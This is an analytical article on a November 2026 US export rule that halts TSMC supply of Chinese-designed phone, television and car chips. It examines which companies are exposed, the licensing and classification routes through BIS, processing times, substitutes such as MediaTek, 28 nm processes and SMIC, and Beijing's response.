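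Black Sesame says it can sell the A2000 anywhere without applying for a licence, so the chip's TPP is presumably below 4,800. The company's chips go up to 1,000 TOPS each. If that figure is for the A2000, it must include operations on zeros that the chip skips, or count 4-bit operations, because 1,000 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second would give a TPP of 8,000.

### Where "spillover" stops being the right word

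The effect on an Amlogic television chip or the Journey 3 can reasonably be called spillover. BIS wants to control AI chips, but the rules also catch these ordinary chips because a foundry can no longer prove what they are. The same is true of the A2000, whose designer had to go to BIS for proof.

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more is a controlled AI chip even if the foundry, the designer and BIS all agree that it will only ever go into cars. Reopening the packaging checks could only help such a chip qualify for the exception, and only if it had few enough transistors. The X9 would have a TPP of at least 4,800 if it meets its target, and the Turing chip could already have one that high.

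The carmakers' best reply is that TPP is a poor measure of what their chips could do in a data centre. It doesn't count memory bandwidth, the speed at which a processor can fetch data, which large language models depend on heavily. The robot version of Nvidia's Thor can read 273 gigabytes per second from its memory, while an H200, which uses HBM, can read 4,800, almost 18 times as much. A buyer who wanted to train models on car chips would need a great many of them and would have to remove them from boards designed for cars.

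That makes a car chip a bad choice for training models, though it still has some use for running finished ones. Chinese companies have already moved Nvidia gaming cards into AI servers, so BIS has a reason to look at the most powerful car chips. That reason will get stronger as designers compete on computing power. 李 expects the next generation of Chinese driving chips to cross the threshold eventually.

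### Reported, confirmed and inferred exposure

李 doesn't say which companies the paused car-chip projects belong to, and reports only that TSMC and Samsung make the carmakers' own chips, except Huawei's.

| Company | Reported effect | What the company has said | Chips probably presumed to be AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nio | None | It has a ruling, and supply is on schedule (Chedongxi) | None known; the NX9031 is cleared |
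| Black Sesame | None by name | It has a ruling on the A2000 and ample stock (网易) | Other chips at 16 nm or below without a ruling |
| Horizon | Some customers worry about supply (李) | Some chips have 4 to 6 months' stock; reviews are under way (杨) | Journey 3, 5 and 6 chips still awaiting rulings |
| Xiaomi | "Affected", according to unnamed sources (Faisal) | No immediate response to a request for comment (Faisal) | Its 3 nm car chip |
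| Xpeng, Li Auto | None by name | No statement in 李's account | Their 5 nm chips, unless BIS has ruled on them |
| Amlogic | None by name | No statement in the accounts of the pause | Its 12 nm and 6 nm chips, unless BIS has ruled on them |

Horizon is probably closer to a solution than Yu's post alone suggests. According to 李, Morgan Stanley believes that the flagship chips that account for about 90% of the company's shipments have already passed the substantive part of the US review and are waiting for the formal ruling. That would explain why Yu was so relaxed about the rest of the review. But a foundry can't ship chips on the basis of a bank's estimate.

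Black Sesame says its stocks are ample and its shipments steady, but the ruling it describes covers only the A2000. Its statement leaves out that the company's older A1000 driving chip can't use the packaging checks now, though it could have before November. The A1000 uses a 16 nm process and performs 58 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of only 464.

Xiaomi's car chip, which isn't due in cars until 2027, is the least certain case. Its 3 nm process alone is enough for the presumption to apply. This could well be the Xiaomi chip whose US review the industry is watching, since 李's article is about cars, but the Xring O3 phone processor is also a 3 nm chip. Xiaomi's current cars use Nvidia processors for driver assistance, so a delay would disrupt the planned switch to its own chip but not existing production.

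Xpeng and Li Auto have more to lose because they already sell cars with their own chips. Volkswagen has chosen Xpeng's Turing chip for cars it will sell in China. Having a German customer doesn't change the result of the test, because Xpeng is still the chip's designer.

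## Getting supply moving again through licences or substitutes

If a foundry stops supplying a chip designed by Unisoc, Amlogic or Xpeng, the designer can ask BIS for approval or build the product around a different chip. BIS can approve a chip through a classification ruling or a licence, and the ruling is usually the better choice for a designer of ordinary chips.

In a ruling, BIS decides which control category a chip belongs in. If it finds the chip is outside 3A090.a, the foundry no longer has to presume otherwise and can ship any quantity to any customer that isn't restricted for another reason. A licence permits particular sales but leaves the chip in the AI category. It names the companies and the end use, and limits the quantity and value. BIS licences normally last four years, but a designer whose phone sells better than expected may reach those limits and need another one sooner.

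For either route, the designer must supply the figures that a foundry may not accept from it, such as peak speed at each bit length, die area and memory. BIS can question these figures, ask for the chip's layout and have Defense Department engineers check the answers. A licence application must also account for the buyer, the packaging company, the recipient and the end user.

News reports differ on whether the foundry or its customer applies for the licence. Both could be right, because US rules let either a US or a foreign company apply when the goods are made abroad. According to TecStudio's *TSMC interrompe pedidos de chips avançados à China por exigência de licença* (2026), TSMC seeks the licences while its customers suspend their orders. The designer knows the chip, and the foundry knows the process and the shipping route, so a good application needs information from both.

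### The review standard

BIS does not seem to have published a review standard for Chinese-designed consumer chips. The standard for real AI chips fits them badly.

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reviewed applications to send 3A090.a chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse a licence unless the applicant persuaded it otherwise. It then moved Nvidia's H200, equivalent chips and less advanced ones to case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have been on sale in the United States when the policy came out, and the exporter must certify that there is enough supply for American customers and that production for China won't take foundry capacity from them. According to Baker McKenzie, the policy covers exports from the United States and requires third-party testing there.

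Xiaomi's Xring O3 phone processor can't meet these conditions. Xiaomi announced it seven months after the policy took effect and doesn't sell phones in the United States, and TSMC would ship the chip from Taiwan. Taken literally, the policy gives an H200 a more favourable review than a phone processor with at most about a tenth of its computing power. The November rule doesn't obviously fix this, because the case-by-case review BIS promised in it is for licences to supply data centres.

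This is probably an accident of drafting, and officials can overcome a presumption of denial when a chip is plainly harmless. But it is another reason to ask for a ruling, which only requires BIS to decide what the chip is.

### How long BIS takes

BIS's official time limits are short, but they exclude the time an applicant spends answering questions, and a complicated chip raises many of them. BIS has nine days to check a licence application and refer it to other departments, which then have 30 days to respond. The government is supposed to settle even a disputed case within 90 days or send it to the president. The target for a classification ruling is 14 days.

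Processing times have varied widely. Reuters reported in August 2025 that BIS took an average of 38 days per application in the 2023 fiscal year, when it handled almost 38,000 applications and denied 2%. It also reported that thousands of applications were stuck at the agency, a backlog one official called the longest in more than 30 years. No figures are available for late 2026, so the best guides are the industry's own guesses, which range from one month to two years.

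The number of new applications shouldn't overwhelm BIS. More than 300 chips are waiting for approval, according to one car-industry estimate. That is less than 1% of the number of applications BIS handled in 2023, but close to the total it had expected the presumption to add in a whole year. Engineers who can judge a processor may also be scarce.

### Will BIS approve phone chips?

The industry source cited by 박 expected phone chips to be approved, but only after a damaging wait. By early December there were no reports that BIS had licensed any phone, television or car chip under the November rule, or issued guidance on how it would treat such chips.

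The first half of the forecast is plausible because most of these chips are far below the AI thresholds, and refusing to license them would do little for US security. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems because they pose less of a threat. The same reasoning applies just as well to a television processor, although BIS didn't exempt consumer chips.

Huawei's experience suggests that licences can restore some supply but may not last. In September 2020, US restrictions cut Huawei off from most advanced chips made abroad. Two months later, Qualcomm said it had a licence to sell Huawei 4G phone processors. So the US government was willing to license consumer chips even for a company it considered a security threat. But TSMC never resumed making phone processors designed by Huawei, and in May 2024 the Commerce Department revoked Qualcomm's licence.

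Xiaomi and Unisoc are better placed because they aren't on the Entity List. Approval seems more likely than not for their ordinary phone chips, but it may not be permanent, since Qualcomm lost its licence.

The second half of the forecast is even more convincing. If TSMC has stopped starting wafers, new chips would arrive about four months after approval. Even if the review took only two months, a carmaker with normal stocks would be running out or have run out by the time they arrived. But if TSMC has only held back finished chips, they could arrive within days of approval.

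### Approved status and licence exceptions

A Chinese company can't become an approved designer, however good its record, unless it moves its headquarters out of China and comes under foreign control. That would defeat the purpose for a phone brand that wants its own chip.

Licence exceptions, which allow certain controlled sales without a licence, don't help much either. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept the Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) exception when it removed several others along with the AI Diffusion Rule. ACM is meant for the supply chain that makes advanced chips. But in January 2025 BIS restricted parts of the exception to chips from approved designers, because it trusted them to report a chip's category accurately.

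An older exception, Notified Advanced Computing, could cover the most powerful car chips. A company selling to a Chinese customer notifies BIS and waits up to 25 days for an answer. But the exception is only for chips that aren't meant for data centres, so a designer would first need BIS to rule on the chip's purpose.

### Goods in transit and the comment period

The November rule also has a temporary clause for shipments already on their way. Morrison Foerster describes it as conditional and lasting 30 days. Faisal gives the deadline as Monday 21 December, probably because 30 days from 19 November is a Saturday.

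In clauses like this, BIS usually requires that the goods were aboard a carrier, under an actual order, on the day the rule took effect. If the same conditions apply here, processors on a plane from Taipei would qualify, but finished chips in TSMC's warehouse would not. Half-finished wafers, which may be most of what a designer has on order, would not qualify either. The clause could therefore let through a delivery or two, which isn't enough to keep a phone in production.

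Companies can also ask BIS to change the rule by submitting comments under the number BIS-2026-0628 by 19 January 2027. A Chinese designer could propose reopening the packaging checks for older processes, or exempting chips below a certain computing power. It would have allies outside China, because six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, according to 이, and they stand to lose business if Chinese designers can no longer use their certificates.

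Commenting takes little effort, but it doesn't suspend the rule, and BIS has no deadline for replying. The January 2025 rule was also an interim final rule, with comments due that March. The biggest change to its foundry provisions came 20 months after that deadline and made them stricter. A company with a halted order can still comment, but planning production around the result would be risky.

### Buying someone else's chip

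For most phone brands, the easiest substitute is a processor from Qualcomm or MediaTek, which TSMC can still ship based on a datasheet. The phone loses little or no performance, so the main drawback is the delay. A processor from another company uses different connections, power chips and camera software, so the brand has to redesign and test the phone and get mobile networks to certify it, which could easily take most of a year.

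Xiaomi is well placed to do this because most of its phones already use these suppliers, though it would give up some control over the design. As a compromise, Xiaomi could have an approved designer customise one of the designer's own chips. MediaTek has made versions of its Dimensity processors for Xiaomi before, including the Dimensity 8300-Ultra. TSMC can accept MediaTek's datasheet for such a chip as long as MediaTek actually designed it.

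Replacing Unisoc would be a much bigger job. MediaTek supplies roughly a third of the world's smartphone processors, or about 370 million a year at the sales level expected for 2026. It would have to make about 30% more to replace the roughly 110 million that Unisoc might sell. The foundry lines that Unisoc left idle could produce many of the extra chips, but the first would still take months. MediaTek would also have one fewer competitor at the cheap end of the market, so brands that already earn very little per phone would probably pay more.

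Television makers can switch from Amlogic to MediaTek or Realtek in much the same way, and their software is simpler to move. Switching is hardest for carmakers. Nio and Xpeng know Nvidia's Orin X well because both used it before they had their own chips. But a carmaker that changes its driver-assistance processor has to adapt its neural networks to the new chip and then repeat safety testing, which can take a year or more. A carmaker that expects a US ruling within three months has little reason to start switching.

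### Going back to 28 nm

Affected customers can generally still use TSMC's 28 nm and 40 nm processes, but these would be a big step back for a phone. TecStudio points out that Apple was already using 16 nm and 14 nm processes for the iPhone 6s in 2015.

The main obstacle is chip size. The table shows roughly how much silicon two designs would need on each process if transistors were packed at the process's full density. The television processor is a hypothetical design with 3 billion transistors.

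| Process | Transistors per square millimetre | Xring O3 (24 billion transistors) | Television processor (3 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 nm | 90 million | 267 mm² | 33 mm² |
| 16 or 12 nm | 30 million | 800 mm² | 100 mm² |
| 28 nm | 15 million | 1,600 mm² | 200 mm² |

At 28 nm the O3 would be about twelve times its present size and almost twice as large as the biggest die a chip-printing machine can expose. Xiaomi would have to remove most of the design, and the rest would not be a high-end phone processor.

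Making the television chip at 28 nm is feasible, but it would be larger and run hotter. TSMC has said that an improved version of its 16 nm process uses 70% less power than 28 nm at the same speed, so moving from that process back to 28 nm would more than triple the power. A television can handle this better than a phone can, though it might need a bigger heat sink or a slower processor.

The chip would also cost more, even though 28 nm wafers are cheaper. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2020 that a foundry's customers paid about $4,000 for a 16 nm wafer and $2,900 for a 28 nm one. A wafer holds about 640 of the 16 nm chips, at 100 square millimetres each, but only about 306 of the 28 nm chips, at 200 square millimetres each. The wafer cost per chip is therefore roughly $6 at 16 nm and $9.50 at 28 nm, before counting defects.

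The designer has to pay for the new layout as well. The consultancy IBS has estimated that a complex new 28 nm design costs around $50 million, or $5 a chip if the company sells 10 million of them. Adapting an existing design should cost less, but it would probably still take at least a year to get from the first changes to mass production. Adapting a design therefore makes sense for a simple chip that the designer expects to sell for many years, such as one for Wi-Fi or a car's dashboard, but much less sense as a way to get through a delay of a few months.

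### Moving to a Chinese foundry

Moving the order to another foreign foundry wouldn't help, because every advanced foundry relies on American machines. Samsung, Intel, GlobalFoundries and Taiwan's UMC would all have to apply the same presumption. BIS also warned that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or lose their favourable status under US export rules, which gives Taiwan and South Korea a strong reason to act against it.

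The serious alternative is SMIC, China's largest foundry, which has made 7 nm phone processors for Huawei since 2023. The US rules could in principle cover SMIC's chips too, since its factories also contain American machines, but BIS has little power to enforce them on sales inside China. TechInsights reported in December 2025 that Huawei's Kirin 9030 used a newer SMIC process, which was still less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes.

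Making the O3 at SMIC on a 7 nm process would roughly double the size of the die, and so roughly halve the number of chips from each wafer. A Unisoc processor designed for 6 nm or 12 nm would lose much less output per wafer. Either company would have to redo its layout to SMIC's specifications, license new circuit blocks and pay for new masks, which would again take a year or more.

SMIC's chips have also been expensive. The Financial Times reported in February 2024 that SMIC charged 40% to 50% more than TSMC for its 7 nm and 5 nm processes, and that the share of its chips that worked was less than a third of TSMC's. At those rates, a working SMIC chip would have cost more than four times as much as a TSMC one. SMIC has had almost three years to improve, so the gap is probably smaller now.

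The bigger problem is finding capacity at SMIC, which doesn't publish how much it has at 7 nm and below. A widely repeated outside forecast from 2025 put it at about 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. If Unisoc wanted to move enough chips for 110 million phones a year, it would need about 15,000 wafers a month, a quarter of the forecast total, assuming a die of 70 square millimetres and that two thirds of the dies work. Huawei already uses much of this capacity for its phones and AI accelerators, and Chinese AI-chip designers that have lost access to TSMC will want the rest. They can probably pay more per wafer than the maker of a cheap phone chip.

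SMIC can't easily expand to meet the demand. Holland & Knight (2024) reported that BIS had adopted a presumption of denial for licences to supply SMIC with anything subject to US rules. The exception is equipment and materials for production on 200 mm wafers, which BIS reviews case by case, but foundries make advanced processors on 300 mm wafers. SMIC therefore has to expand with Chinese, Japanese and European tools, or with American ones it already owns.

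It can offer more at 28 nm and above, where most of its capacity is. Even there it had little spare capacity before the November rule, running at almost 96% of its total capacity in the third quarter of 2025. A designer that accepts a 28 nm chip may find it quicker to stay with TSMC.

### Beijing's response

The Chinese government objected the day after BIS released the rule. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called it "typical economic coercion" and promised "necessary measures" to protect China's interests (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the US persisted, but also asked for consultation (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026).

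Both statements were mainly about the data-centre controls and the licence requirements for other countries. The ministries complained of harm to Chinese companies' normal trade and to semiconductor supply chains. That could include a phone maker's order at TSMC, but neither ministry mentioned phones, televisions or cars. Both ministries spoke before the rule took effect and before anyone had reported a pause, so the omission doesn't show that Beijing considers these chips unimportant.

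The timing seemed to offer a chance to bargain. The commerce ministry made its threat days before a meeting between Presidents Xi and Trump (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*). They discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). There is no public sign that consumer chips came up.

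A political deal could still restart supply faster than BIS can review 300 chips one by one. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions to many companies owned by firms on its lists. Six weeks later it suspended the rule for a year. According to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10*, the suspension followed trade talks between Trump and Xi in which China suspended its newest export controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need for magnets. China could try the same trade again, but the US would find it easier to license phone chips than to suspend a rule it wrote to keep AI computing power from Chinese companies.

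Retaliation could also make things worse for the companies Beijing wants to protect. China opened an antitrust investigation of Qualcomm in October 2025, during an earlier round of the trade dispute. If Beijing punished Qualcomm over the November rule, Chinese phone brands could lose one of the two suppliers best able to replace their halted chips.
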